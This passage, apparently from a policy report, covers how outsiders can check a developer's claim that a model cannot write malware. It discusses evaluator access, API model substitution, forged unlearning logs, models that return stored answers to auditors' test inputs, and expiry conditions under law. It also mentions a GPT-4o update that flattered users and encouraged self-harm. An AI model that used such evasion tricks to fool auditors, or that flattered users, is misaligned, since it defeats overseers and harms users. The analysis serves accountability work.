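A model may also work out something it was never taught. It can produce a proof, a program or a plan by reasoning, because these follow from things it has to know for other purposes, but reasoning can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has described to the model, or a recipe that chemists found by trial and error. The longer a model can reason, and the more it can look up or test along the way, the less a gap in its training data limits it. A developer that relies on such a gap should therefore test the model with search tools and a large token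 budget, even if the model scores at chance when it has to answer immediately.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help in this case. A model that has to work out a dangerous procedure step by step will write much more about it than one that has memorized it, which gives a classifier more text in which to detect it. This helps a developer that runs the model as a service and reads its reasoning, but someone who has downloaded the weights can let the model reason for as long as they like without anyone checking.

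## Having the claim checked and knowing when it expires

Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic weakened Opus 4.7's hacking skills, because they would need a version without the weakening to compare it with, and only Anthropic could supply one. Most claims that a model cannot do something also depend on material the developer holds. A developer that wants others to believe its claim has to let them check it, and has to say which later events would invalidate it.

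### What a checker needs

The access required depends on the limit behind the claim:

| Basis of the claim | What a checker needs | What ordinary customer access would show |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Customer contracts and enforcement records, including cases that the developer flagged but never resolved | The published terms |
| Trained refusal | The final model with filters off, and a version without refusal training | Whether the service answers, but not what blocked it |
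| Wrapper | Every public route to the model, the same model with filters off, and the classifiers' decisions | Whether an attack succeeds, but not how much the filters hold back |
| Removal after training | The weights or supervised fine-tuning, the list of removed facts, and the original model's scores | A low score, which may be misleading |
| Never learned | The weights or supervised fine-tuning, and records of the training data | A low score, which may be misleading |

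For a wrapper, comparing the results with filters on and off matters more than either result alone. If M2 completes 45 of the 50 malware tasks without filters and two with them, the filters account for the drop. If it completes two either way, the test provides almost no evidence about the filters.

In supervised fine-tuning, the checker chooses the training examples and the developer runs the training on its own computers, so the weights never leave the company. The developer has to switch off its usual screening of examples, because a relearning test uses the material that the screening is meant to block.

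Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure about training data. At the lowest, the developer lists the topics and websites it excluded. At the next, it estimates how much sensitive material got past its filters. At the highest, evaluators can query the data themselves under controlled conditions. With that access, a checker could search M2's training data for material on lock-picking instead of relying on the developer's reviewers.

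### What evaluators get

Outside evaluators usually get much less than this. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often had only black-box access, limited and often unverifiable information about the model, and days rather than weeks to work. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is too short to design new tests, repeat failed ones, or test a claim like M2's, which gives each attacker four weeks.

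Some evaluators get deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites as examples the pre-release tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and pilot projects by the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. In the tests of OpenAI's models described earlier, METR also received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals, and the UK institute had filters switched off for its December network test. But the developer still decides whether to give such access, and can offer more of it for a model that it expects to do well.

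Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues explain that the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal its size and design to a competitor. Evaluators who study a classifier closely learn how to get past it, and their notes would help attackers if leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a real attack. Someone who reviews several companies may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time just before a release, when the company has little to spare.

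Companies in other industries handle similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and reading rooms on their own premises. AI developers can also let evaluators run tests through an interface without giving them the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably deal with most of the risk. Some more ambitious tools still need work. For example, secure enclaves, which let parties compute on data without showing it to one another, require everyone to be online at the same time.

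Sometimes a developer describes its internal results without sharing the records. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance was better than nothing, because OpenAI could be embarrassed later if it proved false, but METR could not check it.

### Whether users get the model that evaluators tested

Even a thorough test covers only the model that the evaluators had. The developer may change the model before release, and a company that resells it may serve a different one without saying so. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or another company's model. Any of these could refuse less often than the tested model.

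An auditor can look for substitution by comparing the service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. But honest providers' answers also differ, because they run the same model with different settings and software, so an auditor who treats every difference as fraud will accuse honest companies.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test designed to tolerate such differences by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any normal setting. The experiments used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services that offered one of two open-weight models. The test wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model wrote one answer in ten, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

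These are good results for a test that uses only text, but an auditor couldn't rely on a single flag. Suppose five of 100 services substitute a tenth of their answers. At those rates, the test would catch three or four of them and might also flag six or seven honest ones. The auditor would have to test the flagged services again.

A provider that expects an audit can make detection harder. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier findings that providers can avoid detection by compressing the model, randomly mixing in a substitute, or recognising test questions and sending them to the real model.

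Checking a closed model is harder still, because the auditor has no copy to compare it with. An evaluator could save the model's answers to a set of questions before release and ask the same questions later. A large change in the answers would be a reason to ask the developer what happened, but a small one might come from new server software. Confirming that the model is the same would not show whether the filters are, because the developer can change them separately.

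### Proving what a model learned from

A claim that a model never learned a subject is partly a claim about its training, so checking it requires evidence from the training itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work showing that tests on a finished model can neither reliably confirm nor refute that a particular record was in its training data.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that collects this evidence. At every training step, it records fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after the step. It adds these to a signed chain of records, which nobody can edit without breaking the later links. It also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change in the weights.

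Random replays catch large frauds much more easily than small ones. If the software has a 1% chance of replaying each step, a developer that fakes 300 steps escapes detection about 5% of the time (0.99^300), while one that fakes a single step escapes 99% of the time. The fingerprints make this kind of cheating harder, because a false change to the weights has to affect many of them at once or it will show up in the record.

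The method adds fairly little overhead. On a model with two billion weights, it slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. Earlier cryptographic proofs took up to a second per step for a model with only ten million weights. But Liu and Sharma haven't tested their method on anything near the size of a leading model. Its faster version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machines.

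What a verifier can learn also depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer discloses both the data and the model, the verifier can check whether a given text was in the training data. If only the weights are public, the method still protects against undeclared additions, such as test questions. The method can't certify anything about a model that users can reach only through an interface. It also checks only for particular pieces of text, so confirming that a locksmith's manual is absent doesn't rule out a paraphrase of it.

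### Why a proof of unlearning can be faked

Suppose a developer promises to remove a document's influence by retraining without it, and offers its training log as proof. The log lists the weights at each step and the batch of documents used to reach the next step. A checker repeats some steps and confirms that the resulting weights match the log.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show how to forge such a log without retraining. Each training step changes the weights by the average of the changes that the documents in the batch would produce individually. In a batch of two, the forbidden document might raise a certain weight by 3 and the other might lower it by 1, so the weight rises by 1. Two permitted documents that would raise it by 0 and 2 give the same result, so the developer can write that pair into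 the log instead and keep the old model.

With millions of weights, the match won't be exact, but it doesn't have to be. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a checker has to accept any step that satisfies

distance(recorded weights, recomputed weights) ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The forger tries many random batches of permitted documents and keeps the one that comes closest. Thudi and colleagues did this with standard models and datasets. They conclude that neither the final weights nor the log can prove unlearning. A developer can only show that it ran a suitable procedure, and only if it designed that procedure so that outsiders could inspect it.

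Later researchers have disputed how practical the forgery is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) describes one study that found exact forgery unrealistic with the arithmetic computers use, and another that found forgery difficult and detectable. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that resist two known forging methods. A forger may well get caught, but a log is still weak evidence if the company under suspicion wrote it.

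A forged log matters less for a claim about what M2 can do today, because relearning attacks test the current weights. But those tests can also mislead if the developer controls the answers the checker sees. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two such deceptions for small image-recognition models. One changed only the network's last layer. The other left the model unchanged and returned stored answers when it recognised the checker's test images. About 97% of these fakes passed checks based on the model's outputs.

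Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after the supposed unlearning, and rejected more than 99% of the fakes. Their method doesn't need the weights, but it needs software that runs the real model and reports its activity faithfully. Because the method tests for changed activity rather than lost knowledge, a language model whose activity RMU has scrambled might pass this check and still fail a relearning test.

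### Easy to test, impossible to recall

Publishing the weights solves most of these problems. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, examine its internal activity and run as many trials as they can afford, without asking permission or signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also show which model they tested by publishing a checksum, a short code that is computed from the model file and changes if any part of the file does. People are therefore much more likely to discover a false claim about an open-weight model.

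By then, the developer can do little about it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testing found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If M2's developer published the weights and a tester then refuted its claim, the developer could correct the claim on its website but could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

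A corrected version of an open-weight model helps only those who install it. Tse and colleagues point out that developers who have built products on the old version may never switch. Someone who wants the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the old file. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a wider safety margin for open-weight models. They also suggest releasing a model in stages, so that outsiders can refute a claim while the developer can still act on the result.

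### What the law requires

A false claim can also be illegal. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits frontier developers from saying anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

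The ban applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that reaches the same ability with less computing is outside it. Catastrophic risk means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and only certain kinds of incident count, such as those involving expert-level help with a biological weapon. For hacking, the definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a false statement that M2 can't help a person write malware might not break this law.

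Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to the large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

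SB 53 doesn't require an outside evaluation. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent, if any, outsiders took part. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

The EU asks for more, though partly on a voluntary basis. The AI Act itself is binding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the accompanying code of practice as a voluntary tool for complying with it. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) make several commitments that bear directly on a claim of this kind:

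- Their safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how they release the model.
- After release, they must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be acceptably safe.
- They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.
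- They must state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold.

The code also requires testers to try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Charnock and colleagues add that the code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most outside evaluations, which is just enough for one of M2's four-week trials. However, the full reports go to the EU's AI Office and the public gets a summary at most, so a customer may still lack the evidence to judge the claim.

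American consumer law has no computing threshold. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, including statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. "Our model cannot help write malware" is a factual claim, and a developer that had tested only whether the model refused plain requests would have a weak basis for it. Private citizens can't sue under this act, so the Commission has to bring the case.

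### Events that end a claim

A dated claim can be true and still be out of date. If someone invents a new jailbreak in January 2027, M2's refusal rate on 1 December 2026 stays what it was, but it no longer tells anyone how the model will respond to a determined user. These events should end a claim, or at least suspend it until the developer has repeated its tests:

| Event | Claims that end | Claims that may still hold |
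|---|---|---|
| A new attack method | Those about refusals, filters or unlearning that the attack might defeat | Usage policy; knowledge that the model never learned |
| New tools or better supporting software | Those about missing abilities, and any that relied on the model's weakness at long tasks | Usage policy; fixed restrictions that cover the new tools |
| A new fine-tuning service | Those about refusals and unlearning, for the customers who use it | Usage policy; filters, if they also cover the customised models |
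| A model update | All those that rest on tests of the old version | Usage policy |
| Stolen weights | Those about account bans and filters, as far as the thief is concerned | Missing abilities, if the tests included fine-tuning |

Tools are the easiest of these to overlook, because the model doesn't change. Improved software alone made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting flaws. A developer that gives its model web search or a larger token budget has therefore changed the system its claim describes. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release. Under the EU code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few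 exceptions.

Theft is different because outsiders may not hear about it. Signatories of the EU code must report a serious security breach involving their model, including theft of the weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. Under SB 53, developers must report theft only if it leads to death or injury, and the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. A customer relying on a claim about filters should therefore ask the developer to promise to warn them if the weights are stolen.

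M2's developer could add this to its claim about the wrapper:

> This claim ends on 28 February 2027. It ends sooner if we change the model, weaken its filters, give it new tools, start selling fine-tuning, or learn that someone has copied the weights. It also ends if anyone shows us an attack that produces three working programs within the stated time and budget. We will announce the end of the claim within two working days.

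### What the developer can repair

A developer can change a service's usage policy at any time and enforce the new terms against existing customers. If it has published a model's weights under a permissive licence, it can attach a stricter licence to the next version, but people who have the old version can keep using it.

Filters are the quickest technical limit to repair. The developer can block a newly discovered jailbreak without changing the model, as Anthropic did before it brought Fable 5 back. The repair may block more harmless requests, and it does nothing about answers that attackers already have. If someone steals the weights, changes to the filters won't affect the stolen copy.

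Refusals take longer to change, because the developer has to retrain the model and check that nothing else got worse. The developer can then replace the old model for everyone at once if it runs as a closed service, but not the copies that people have downloaded.

A gap in the model's knowledge is the hardest limit to restore. If a developer discovers that its training-data filter missed thousands of dangerous documents, it can train a new model from scratch, which is expensive, or try unlearning, which usually hides knowledge instead of removing it. If the model is offered as a closed service, the developer can put filters in front of it in the meantime. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this. It also can't reverse the change if someone else teaches the model the missing subject and publishes the result.

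### When open-weight models catch up

A claim can also lose its importance even if it stays true. Suppose M2's filters work perfectly, but an open-weight model without filters becomes just as good at writing malware. An attacker then has no reason to spend four weeks on M2.

An open-weight model may soon match M2 at hacking. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (July 2026) estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the ability. More recent estimates fall within that range. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind. If M2 was among the best models at hacking when it came out on 1 December 2026, and the gap in cybersecurity stays the same, an open-weight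 model could match it by June or July 2027.

M2's filters would still have some use after that day. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, so a non-expert with $1,000 might still find M2 more convenient. The lag also varies between subjects, and a developer of open-weight models may have filtered out some of the most dangerous material. The developer of M2 should therefore compare its model with the best open-weight models, after fine-tuning away their refusals, on the 50 malware tasks rather than on a general benchmark.

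The EU code already accounts for this effect. It doesn't require signatories to protect a model's weights from theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. That is sensible if the open-weight model is better at everything, since a thief would gain nothing. But the code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and a model that is worse overall could still be better at the task a thief wants it for.
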